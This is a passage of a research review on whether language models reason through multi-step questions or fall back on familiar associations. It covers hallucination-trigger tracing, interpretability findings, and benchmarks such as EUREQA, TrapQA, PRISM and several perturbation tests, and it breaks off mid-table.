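These results contradict the strict assumption, because the errand shifts the balance. They fit the weaker version well, since the shift is limited and a strong enough cue can outweigh it. The size of the shift is only approximate, because the coffee-shop prompts differ from the car-wash prompts in more than the need for a car. The experiment measured the strength of the models' preferences but did not trace them to the training text.

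The rest of the prompt can also affect whether instructions work. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same kind of instructions that Jo had used. On their own, the instructions produced the right answer in all 100 trials, and every response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in real products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. The test covered only one question and one model, but the results suggest that the prompt can change which path determines the answer.

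### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Earlier work suggested that a familiar statement can override the information in the prompt. Hu and colleagues cite McKenna and colleagues (2023), who studied natural language inference, the task that HANS tests. McKenna and colleagues found that models may rely on whether the second sentence appeared in their training data rather than whether the first sentence supports it.

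In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find which words trigger an error. In one example, Olmo-7B, a small open model, had to name a successful singer born in New York, starting from the letters "El". Elvis Crespo would have been correct, but the model named singers born elsewhere. Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, because John composed songs for the film and the word "never" didn't prevent the association.

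Their unit of analysis is the subsequence, a set of tokens that appear in the prompt in a given order but not necessarily side by side. They measure how strongly a subsequence is associated with an answer as

Ψ = log [P(answer appears | subsequence is in the prompt) / P(answer appears)]

If a name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those where the prompt contains the subsequence, then Ψ is log 20, or about 3. If the subsequences act independently, their Ψ values add up, and the model hallucinates when the total for a wrong answer exceeds the total for the right one.

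Sun and colleagues also suggest why models tend to favor common associations. In a simplified model of training, the correction to an association is limited by the product of how often the subsequence occurs and how far the model's prediction is from the data. Rare associations therefore get only small corrections, even when the model is badly wrong about them. Hu and colleagues start from the effect of frequency, so this supplies an explanation that their theory lacks.

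The same framework covers the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. Sun and colleagues attribute this to associations that models learn in only one direction.

Researchers tested whether a subsequence triggers a hallucination by keeping it and replacing the rest of the prompt, either with random tokens or with text written by another language model. They then checked whether the same hallucination came back. When they kept half the tokens, it came back 46.5% of the time on average in Llama-70B and 42.5% in Olmo-7B, compared with 19.8% and 27.5% for tokens chosen by the best standard method.

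Those averages cover seven kinds of prompt. Some are based on yes-or-no questions, where the same wrong answer may recur fairly easily. Biographies are probably a harder test, and their rates were lower, at 29% for Llama-70B and 17.3% for Olmo-7B.

They also found a case in GPT-4o. Asked to summarise a paper from its link on the preprint server arXiv, the model instead described another, much more famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". The trigger included pieces of the link and the digits "1410". GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when they replaced the request with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon and changed the last digits of the link.

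Because Olmo-7B's training data are public, Sun and colleagues also searched them for the associations. For each trigger and hallucinated answer, they calculated how often documents containing the trigger also contained the answer. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the hallucination. Hu and colleagues lacked this kind of frequency evidence, but it comes from one small model, and nobody retrained Olmo with different frequencies to test whether they cause the hallucinations. The method also doesn't separate errors on facts the model knew from errors on facts it had never learned.

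### Watching the wrong meaning take over

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens in a language model between the prompt and the answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each updating a list of numbers for every position in the text. At each layer, the researchers take the list at the position where the answer will appear and find the words it most resembles, using the same step that normally turns the final layer's list into a prediction.

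They then draw links between these words. To test a link from one word to another, they find the prompt token that most supports the first word, replace it with an unrelated token, and run the model again. The link's strength is how much the second word's probability falls, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.2 gives a strength of 0.3.

Bhatia and colleagues ran their main experiments on four small models, with between 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B had to interpret "bank" in a text where the word "river" should have made the meaning clear. The words at the answer position fitted a river in earlier layers but shifted towards finance in later ones, and the model gave the financial answer. The researchers call this drift, and they report that a score for how well the words fit the context strongly predicts errors.

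This example is close to a semantic shortcut, because the prompt contained the clue and the model lost track of it. However, the intervention changes only the prompt, so it cannot show that word associations in the training data caused the drift. Bhatia and colleagues also say that their method does not fully break down the model's computation. They hypothesize that an associative pathway competes with a contextual one, but they haven't isolated either pathway.

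Their main comparison is even weaker evidence. They had a judge model score how faithful explanations from different methods were. Explanations from their method averaged 0.71 out of 1, and those from the next best method averaged 0.59. But they also gave the judge the prompt, the model's answer and the correct label, and its instructions favoured explanations that named the right clue in the prompt. An explanation could therefore score well without accurately describing the model's computation.

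### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Lindsey and colleagues approximated parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more interpretable network made of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They mapped how the features influenced one another, then tested the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

One set of experiments examined how Claude decides whether to answer a question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". Post-training had apparently taught it to abstain when acting as an assistant.

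In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress them. That happens for Michael Jordan, and the model answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in both directions:

- **Batkin:** strengthening the "known" features made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.
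- **Jordan:** suppressing the "known answer" features sometimes made the model respond with words that suggested uncertainty.

This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous member of their team.

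An association can also make a model answer when it should abstain, as the familiar name did in the Karpathy error. Once the model was answering, a well-known paper from the same field was a reasonable guess. It isn't clear that the model failed to use something it knew, because nobody established that it knew any of Karpathy's papers.

The account is also incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, though under this account it should have. Many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

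### Association and reasoning in the same answer

The Dallas experiment, in which swapping Texas for California changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento, is good evidence that models can reason and don't answer only by association. In further tests on the same sentence, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one part of the two-step route at a time.

Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. The model then named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for naming a capital but left those for Texas largely unchanged. Directly suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These results would be expected if the model finds the state, separately represents that the question asks for a capital,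 and combines the two.

Real composition therefore coexists with the more direct association between Dallas and Austin, even within one answer. Both lead to Austin here, so the association does no harm, and the experiment cannot show which would determine the answer if they led to different ones. In the car wash example they do lead to different answers, and the models' answers depended on how strong each was.

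## How do entity questions test whether a model follows the reasoning path?

Entity questions ask a model to identify an entity, such as a person, film or company, from its relations to other entities. They are useful for testing whether a model takes shortcuts because databases record millions of such relations, so a program can generate large numbers of questions and check that each has only one answer.

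EUREQA, by Li and colleagues, is an early example of such a test. The models they tested are long out of date, but its simple design shows what this kind of test needs to get right.

### Building a question layer by layer

The shortest EUREQA questions have one layer, like the earlier one about *Gardener of Eden* and *J. Edgar*. Each layer has a hidden entity, a fact about it, and a relation that connects it to another entity. To make the question deeper, the program replaces *J. Edgar* with "Film B" and describes Film B by a fact and a relation of its own. The program repeats this to build questions with up to five layers, in which only the last entity keeps its name.

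| Layer | Hidden entity | Fact | Relation to the next entity | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person A | Produced *Gardener of Eden* | Starred in Film B | Leonardo DiCaprio |
| 2 | Film B | Brian Grazer produced it | Company C made it | *J. Edgar* |
| 3 | Company C | Produced *Invictus* | Person D founded it | Malpaso Productions |
| 4 | Person D | Starred in *Every Which Way but Loose* | Produced Film E | Clint Eastwood |
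| 5 | Film E | Malpaso Productions made it | Person F starred in it | *The Stars Fell on Henrietta* |

This question ends by stating that Person F is Brian Dennehy, and the solver works backward from there. Malpaso made only one film starring Dennehy, *The Stars Fell on Henrietta*. Its producers include Clint Eastwood and David Valdes, but only Eastwood starred in *Every Which Way but Loose*. Eastwood founded Malpaso, which made *J. Edgar* with Grazer as a producer. DiCaprio starred in that film and also produced *Gardener of Eden*.

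Li and colleagues gave this question to the models as a worked example, but it has some flaws. Layer 5 names Malpaso, the company that layer 3 hides. Grazer and Malpaso both worked on *Changeling* (2008) too, so a solver who picks that film in layer 2 has to go back. A model might also guess DiCaprio from *Gardener of Eden* alone, without solving any layer below the first.

The chains come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. A program started from a well-known entity and took random steps to related ones. Li and colleagues accepted a relation only if it led to more than one entity, because a one-to-one relation would reveal the next entity. For example, the program could follow Tiger Woods's awards, since he has won several, but not his college, since DBpedia lists only Stanford. ChatGPT then turned the database entries into sentences.

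In an easy question, each fact is enough to identify its entity. For example, DBpedia lists only one person, Jason Connery, whose father is Sean Connery. A model can therefore answer an easy question from the first layer and ignore the other four. In a hard question, the fact fits several entities, so the solver also needs the relation. For example, "its parent company is Comcast" fits both NBCUniversal and Xfinity.

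Two filters removed unsuitable questions. The viability filter looked up each layer's fact and relation in DBpedia and kept the chain only if exactly one entity satisfied both. The knowledge filter was meant to ensure that the models knew the facts. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT three times whether each statement in the chain was correct, and kept the question if the majority answer was yes for every statement.

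The finished benchmark has 2,991 questions. Of these, 428 easy questions and 1,363 hard questions have five layers. The other 1,200 are hard questions with one to four layers, 300 at each depth. Li and colleagues made these by removing layers from the same 300 chains, so the final answer stays the same as the depth changes.

### What EUREQA found

The table gives each model's accuracy when its prompt included two worked examples.

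| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 5 layers, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 63.7% | 61.7% | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.8% |
| ChatGPT | 53.3% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 49.3% | 23.5% | 28.6% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 38.9% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 61.9% as the questions got deeper, but nearly all of the fall came between one layer and two. This is strange for a model that works through the layers in order. If GPT-4 solved each layer 76% of the time and had to get all of them right, it would answer only about 25% of the five-layer questions (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). It may have used overlapping clues to recover from mistakes, or it may have guessed from the clues in the first layer. Those clues are the same at every depth, except that questions with two or more layers hide the second entity's name. Hiding that name removes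 a strong cue, but if GPT-4 was guessing from the first layer, hiding names further down would make little difference.

GPT-4's higher score on the easy set also fits this explanation, although it is reasonable to use a fact that settles the question by itself.

Two computer science PhD students averaged 95% on 50 hard five-layer questions. They could search DBpedia while the models worked closed-book, so this result mainly shows that the answers can be found. In a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant database entries for 300 such questions, with the correct entity always among the candidates. GPT-4 scored 62.0%, almost the same as without the entries, so a lack of facts was apparently not what limited it.

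Li and colleagues also read 20 of GPT-4's wrong answers. In 80% of them, the model chose a plausible but wrong entity partway through. In one case, it identified the founder of a rocket company as Elon Musk of SpaceX, when the chain required Jeff Bezos of Blue Origin.

### Were the models taking shortcuts?

A model can make mistakes in a long deduction even when no association misleads it. To show that semantic shortcuts caused the errors, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's accuracy with how closely the names in each question were related to the answer. They measured this with a sentence encoder, a small model that converts text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists, and averaged the similarity between the answer and the other named entities. GPT-4 was more accurate when this average was higher. They argue that a model that followed the reasoning path would be equally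 accurate at every level of similarity.

That is only true if similarity is unrelated to difficulty, and the two are probably related. If two films have the same director and much of the same cast, the same articles are likely to discuss both, and the facts connecting them may be easier to recall even for a model that is reasoning properly. The encoder also received only the names, and nobody checked how often the entities appeared together in training text.

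GPT-4 also did about as well on long questions as on short ones when similarity was equal, especially at low similarity. Difficulty of recall can't easily explain this, because a model that solved every layer should still find five layers harder than one. The evidence is a little thin, however, because most depths have only 300 questions. The accuracy curve also looks smoother than the underlying data, because each point covers a range that overlaps with its neighbours.

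The knowledge filter is also weak. It only required ChatGPT to say yes to true statements, so a model that says yes to everything would pass. Recognising a fact is also easier than recalling it. A model might agree that Brian Dennehy starred in *The Stars Fell on Henrietta* but fail to recall the film when it has to search through his work, and the reversal curse makes such gaps plausible. The test with retrieved facts largely resolves this objection for GPT-4, but Li and colleagues did not run that test on the other models.

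A response counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so a model could list DiCaprio among several candidates, choose someone else, and still get the point. Longer responses have more chances to include the right name this way, which may explain some of GPT-4's improvement from 46.9% without worked examples to 61.9% with them.

EUREQA is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 often failed to follow a reasoning path even when it had the facts, but weaker evidence that it followed associations instead. The benchmark's project page, *Are LLMs following the correct reasoning paths?*, has results only for older models (ChatGPT, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4).

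### Questions that association cannot answer

EUREQA questions are designed to mislead the model. The opposite approach is to remove helpful associations and test whether the model can still find the answer. Researchers have mostly done this with two-hop questions, which link two facts. Models often fail these even when they answer both component questions correctly. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). Later studies of models' internal activity found that a model may correctly retrieve the linking entity but not use it in its later layers.

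A correct answer to a two-hop question, like the answer "Shakespeare" to the Hamlet question, doesn't show whether the model followed the reasoning path. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year's Games. But a model could also answer correctly because Johansson is American and many texts mention her alongside the United States, or because the United States is a good guess for many questions.

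The test set therefore excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training, as well as cases in which a model could guess the answer from part of the question. This left 7,232 test cases. The filter for co-occurrence can only be approximate, because developers of most leading models do not publish their training text and researchers have to search public collections. It also removes only direct links between the first entity and the answer.

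Yang and colleagues looked at questions for which a model knew both component facts and had to answer without writing out any steps. When the linking entity was a country, the best models got about 80% of these right. When it was a year, as in the Johansson question, they got only about 5%. Models can therefore combine facts without a shortcut, but this ability depends heavily on the kind of fact. A test with only one kind could have been misleading about how well models do this. The models did much better when they could write out the steps.

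Invented facts make a stricter test, because no training text could have linked them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. These successes are convincing evidence of reasoning, because the model can't have seen the invented person together with the answer. It is harder to interpret the failures, since a model may store facts from a short round of fine-tuning differently from those it learned in pretraining.

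Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that combine real but largely unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, which has no obvious association with his age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four hops.

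These scores aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, because the questions are different and Greenblatt chose unrelated facts by judgement instead of searching training text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the model more tokens to process before answering but no new information. It scored 46% without them. The model has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He estimated that there was a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the score.

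### Checking the facts separately

Entity questions test whether a model can combine facts when association doesn't help. TrapQA, which Hu and colleagues published in July 2026 alongside their latent key-task model, tests whether a model uses a fact it knows when a similar candidate competes with the right one. The larger of its two parts has 2,925 questions about scientists, each with two short questions, called probes, that check whether the model knows the relevant facts.

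Hu and colleagues began with profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages. They removed the names, converted each profile into a list of numbers and looked for pairs with similar lists. Two nearly empty profiles can look alike because they contain so little, so the researchers reduced the similarity scores of such pairs. A pair whose shorter profile had seven entries, for instance, kept half of its score. This process produced 2,958 pairs, 33 of which they later rejected as invalid.

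For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both scientists and then a decisive statement that rules one of them out. In one question, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. The description is of a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society. The decisive statement is that this scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which leaves Witten. The two probes are "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. Hu and colleagues put the main question and each probe to the model in separate conversations, so that none could serve as a hint for the others.

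Each main question had two versions. In the names-only version, the model saw the two names and the description. In the other, it also saw both full profiles, so it could compare them without recalling anything. The models had no access to search. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when both probes were right | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
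|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 0% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 0% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 0% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 0% | 6.25% | 53.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50% | 0% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
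| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15% | 0% | 2.59% | 80.43% |

Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors on TrapQA, whereas supplying facts had not helped GPT-4 on EUREQA. The two benchmarks seem to test different weaknesses. A five-layer EUREQA question is still a long puzzle when the model is given every fact. A TrapQA question needs only one or two facts, and the hard part is recalling them at the right moment.

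More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal and GPT-5.2 only slightly. Gemini made 73 errors at low effort and 92 at high effort. That difference of 19 questions out of 2,925 could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that more thinking helped Gemini.

Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because Gemini wrote the questions. It may have chosen decisive facts that it recalls reliably or worded them in ways that it processes easily. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against ranking it with the other models. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the ranking, since every model they tested made errors on questions where it answered both probes correctly.

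### How many of the errors involve known facts?

For Claude at low effort, about 61% of the errors came on questions where it answered both probes correctly. It got both probes right on 76.34% of all questions, and on those it got the main question wrong 18.99% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 14.5% of all questions. Its total error rate was 23.90%, so the share is

0.7634 × 0.1899 ÷ 0.2390 ≈ 0.61

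This is 424 of 699 errors. No model got both probes wrong in more than 5.50% of its errors.

The error rate on questions where a model got both probes right is a better measure of how badly it uses its knowledge than this share is. Gemini has the highest shares in the table, around 80%, because it knew the facts for nearly every question and so made few other kinds of error. Its error rate on questions with both probes right was only 2–3%. Claude's improvement with more thinking is also clearer in this error rate, which fell from 18.99% to 2.62%.

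The shares may also be too high, because the probes are yes-or-no questions and a model can guess the answers. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other will get both probes right half the time. Claude at low effort got exactly one probe right on 667 questions. If all of these were unlucky guesses, there should be about 667 more questions on which the guess was lucky. If Claude got the main question wrong equally often on those, about 40% of the time, they would account for about 266 of the 424 errors. The share of errors on facts that Claude really knew would then be about 23% instead of 61%.

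That estimate is close to a worst case and probably too pessimistic, because the same calculation for Claude at high effort predicts 107 errors from lucky guesses, but Claude made only 66 errors with both probes right. Gemini's results are the least vulnerable to lucky guesses. At low effort, it made 57 errors with both probes right and only 16 with exactly one right, so lucky guesses could explain only a minority of the 57. So knowledge-deployment failures are real, but their exact shares are less certain than reporting them to two decimal places implies.

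The difficulty, at least, extends beyond scientists. Hu and colleagues wrote another 1,500 questions in the same format about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 92.8% of the athlete questions, 90.4% of the musician questions and 82.6% of the building questions.

### Do models just pick the more famous name?

If common associations cause these errors, a model might choose whichever scientist appears more often in its training text. Hu and colleagues tested this with a fame score based on the length, views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.30% of the questions.

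Fame had the opposite effect, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude at low effort erred on 17.40% of those questions and 34.19% of the rest. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the figures were 8.20% and 13.52%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a more specific association, such as one between a person and a particular award or university. This is plausible, but they did not measure those associations. Fame may also have two opposing effects. It could make a model more likely to choose the wrong name, but it also means that the model has learned more about that person, including the fact that rules them out. Almost any model has learned that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, which is the fact needed to reject him.

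The probes offer some support for this. In all eight settings, when a model got only one probe right, it made more errors if the one it missed was about the wrong candidate. Knowing why the wrong person is wrong therefore seems to matter more than confirming that the right person fits. For Gemini at high effort, the error rate was 40.00% when it missed the probe about the wrong candidate and 7.69% when it missed the other, though these rates come from only 40 and 26 questions.

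Even when the probe answers did not determine the choice, the models did not favour the more famous candidate. On questions where they answered exactly one probe correctly, they picked that candidate between 44.68% and 50.00% of the time. This counts against the simplest reading of the latent key-task model, in which language models follow the more common path, but it could still be consistent with a version based on the frequency of specific facts.

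### Everyday questions

The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions like the car wash question. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is tempting but defeats the purpose. The prompt contains the information needed to see this. In one question, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. At least one model chose to walk.

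Hu and colleagues took the tempting associations from a large survey in which people gave the first words that a cue brought to mind. GPT turned them into scenarios, Claude checked the scenarios, and the researchers removed weak ones by hand. DeepSeek, without its reasoning mode, got 36.4% of the questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT-5.2 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. At least one of the four models failed on 211 of the 500 questions. Gemini also did best on the scientist questions, which it had written. Because it did best here on questions written by GPT, its good results on the scientist questions are unlikely to be due only to having written them.

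The errors appeared in many kinds of situation. They were more common when a machine had to be present for a test, where at least one model missed 49 of 83 questions, than when a label was attached to an object that needed scanning, where at least one missed 8 of 66.

This part gives weaker evidence about shortcuts than the scientist questions do. Hu and colleagues report no matching versions without the tempting option, so some errors may come from misreading the situation. Some answers also depend on convention. In one question, the correct way to tell a projection operator about a spare cable during a live show is to use the show chat instead of walking over. Someone who has never worked in a theatre could reasonably get that wrong without taking a shortcut.

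### Sorting errors by their source

TrapQA looks closely at one kind of failure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to cover more of them with a benchmark of 9,448 items in 65 tasks. They wrote separate groups of items for four sources of error:

- **Missing knowledge:** the model never learned what it needs. These items cover recent news, private information, invented entities and specialist subjects.
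- **Wrong knowledge:** the model has stored something false or outdated, or confuses two entities.
- **Reasoning errors:** the model has the facts but fails to combine them. To ensure that it has them, most of these items include the necessary information in the prompt.
- **Instruction errors:** the model breaks an explicit rule about format, length or language.

Of the 24 models tested, 23 had a higher error rate on reasoning than on missing knowledge, wrong knowledge or instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error rate, with 6.35% on missing knowledge, 13.80% on wrong knowledge, 19.68% on reasoning and 15.77% on instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had an error rate of 54.50% on reasoning, much higher than its rate in any other category.

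The benchmark can't show that most hallucinations come from bad reasoning, because the rates depend on how difficult the items in each group are. The reasoning group includes competition mathematics, and easier problems would have produced a lower rate from the same models. Wu and colleagues also call every lost point "hallucination", so a correct answer of the wrong length counts as one, though it would not under the broad definition used here.

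PRISM also sorts questions rather than individual errors, so if a model fails a reasoning item because it misread the prompt, the benchmark still records a reasoning error. TrapQA's probes are more informative about the cause of an error, because they test whether the same model knows the facts behind each question. PRISM is more useful for comparing models or seeing how a change to a model affects each group of items.

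Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to maths problems. Its error rate fell from 94.99% to 89.09% on the maths items, but rose from 43.15% to 67.02% on wrong knowledge, from 11.95% to 29.56% on missing knowledge, and from 35.28% to 61.87% on instructions. They see this as evidence of a trade-off between reasoning and the other abilities. However, a small model trained only on maths may simply forget other things, and Claude Opus 4.5, a reasoning model, was among the better models in all four groups.

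## What happens when familiar problems are reworded or their rules changed?

EUREQA and TrapQA use questions written to make a shortcut fail. Researchers also use perturbation tests, in which they change a problem that models already solve and check whether the models still solve it. If the required reasoning stays the same but accuracy falls, the models were probably relying on something in the original form, such as a remembered answer or familiar wording.

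An invented problem shows the four main kinds of change. The original is "Anna has 5 apples and buys 3 more. How many does she have?"

| Change | Altered problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar has 14 pears and buys 9 more. How many does he have? | 23 |
| Irrelevant addition | Anna has 5 apples and buys 3 more, 2 of which are small. How many does she have? | 8 |
| Disguised vocabulary | Anna has 5 wugs and daxes 3 more, where "dax" means "buy". How many does she have? | 8 |
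| Altered rule | Here, "buy" means "give away". Anna has 5 apples and buys 3. How many does she have? | 2 |

Changing a rule also changes the reasoning a problem requires, so a lower score is harder to interpret. The model may have followed the usual rule instead of the one in the prompt, or the new rule may just be harder to apply.

An early and influential test was *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turned grade-school maths problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models often did worse when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant clause had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over several days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The models tested are now old, and the test has a weakness, because details in school maths problems usually matter and a model may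 have treated the added clause as relevant for that reason.

### Disguised languages

In a linguistics olympiad puzzle, the solver sees a few translated sentences from a language they are unlikely to know and has to work out the grammar from these examples to translate more. A language model might already know some of the language and translate without using the examples.

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the spelling to try to prevent this. For each puzzle, experts wrote letter-swapping rules that preserve the patterns a solver needs. For example, if an invented language forms "tamoka" (houses) from "tamo" (house), the disguised version might form "riluni" from "rilu". The plural still adds two letters to the end, but knowing the original language no longer helps.

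The benchmark has 1,203 questions, divided into 6,995 sub-questions. Khouja and colleagues report that the best reasoning models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the disguised ones. In a randomised study, people's scores on the two versions differed much less.

The strongest evidence that models used prior knowledge comes from a further test in which the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview then scored about 7% on the puzzles in their original spelling but below 1% on the disguised versions, so it must have got the extra answers from somewhere other than the examples.

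### A famous puzzle in disguise

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, disguised two logic puzzles whose solutions are widely available online, the "Zebra" puzzle and the similar "Einstein" puzzle. Each describes five houses in a row, and the solver uses a list of clues to work out each resident's nationality, house colour, drink, pet and brand of tobacco. The deductions don't depend on what the items are, so replacing colours with kinds of music leaves the logic unchanged.

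Beyer and Reed first reworded the clues in a uniform style, then replaced the contents of one to five categories. The disguised clues below are illustrations based on their templates.

| Original | Reworded | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| The Brit lives in a Red house. | The british is the person who likes red. | The baker is the fan of rock. |
| The Norwegian lives next to the Blue house. | The norwegian is on the left or right of the person who likes blue. | The teacher is on the left or right of the fan of jazz. |

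A model's score was the share of the 25 cells in the solution grid that it filled in correctly. Placing the items at random within each category would give 20% on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle but scored close to 20% when all five categories were new. Their scores also fell to about 20% when the categories stayed the same and only the items changed, for instance from yellow to azure. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 handled up to two new categories but did worse with more.

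The reworded clues are rather awkward, but this doesn't explain the fall, because most models did better on the reworded Zebra puzzle than on the original, with GPT-4o mini reaching 97%. R1's mistakes also suggest recall. In the partly disguised puzzles that Beyer and Reed examined, it filled in the familiar rows perfectly and made errors only in the disguised ones. A model working only from the clues would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because the rows depend on one another.

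The size of the fall is less certain because one clue is ambiguous. It places the green house "on the left of" the white house, meaning immediately to the left. In 28% of the wrong answers that Beyer and Reed examined, the GPT models misread a clue about position, often by taking "to the left" to mean "somewhere to the left". The Einstein puzzle has more than one solution if the clue is read that way. In one, the green house is first, the white house is last, and the Norwegian, not the German, owns the fish. This solution satisfies every clue but matches the expected grid in only 4 of 25 cells, for a score of 16%.

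A model that remembers the famous solution avoids this problem, but it may not if it solves the disguised version from scratch. Still, 78% of the examined GPT answers contained reasoning that made no sense, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Sums that read as questions

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) disguises simple addition. Each prompt assigns a symbol to every digit, the plus sign and the equals sign, then gives a sum in those symbols. In one prompt, 3 is "what", 4 is "is", 8 is "the", 2 is "capital", 5 is "of" and the plus sign is "France". The sum 34825 + 6071 = becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer is 40896, but the sentence suggests "Paris".

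The researchers used the same five sums with increasingly meaningful symbols and ran each one ten times. The table shows the share of right answers.

| What the symbols spell out | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a long answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
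| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

Few of the errors came from models answering the sentence instead of doing the sum. Even in the last row, R1 did this in 10% of attempts, o1 did it in 6%, and the other two models never did. GPT-4o attempted the sum every time but usually got it wrong, so the familiar words seem to have interfered with the decoding or the addition.

Another possible cause is that some of the sentences include "answer in one word". A model that obeys this will leave out its working, which would hurt GPT-4o more than o1, because o1 reasons before it answers. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may matter, but it can't explain why GPT-4o also did worse when the symbols spelled out a statement. The results also need some caution because the scores for GPT-4o and R1 are identical in four of the five rows, which would be a surprising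 coincidence and may be an error in the published table.

### Rules that conflict with habit

The expression 2 + 3 × 4 normally equals 14 because multiplication comes first. If a prompt says that addition comes first, the answer is 20. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used rule changes like this to test whether models follow a stated rule or fall back on the usual one. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and kept the 472 that were solvable.

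They compared two ways of training the same models. Outcome supervision rewards only a right final answer, while process supervision also evaluates the steps.

| Model | Training | Usual rules | Altered rules | Gap in points |
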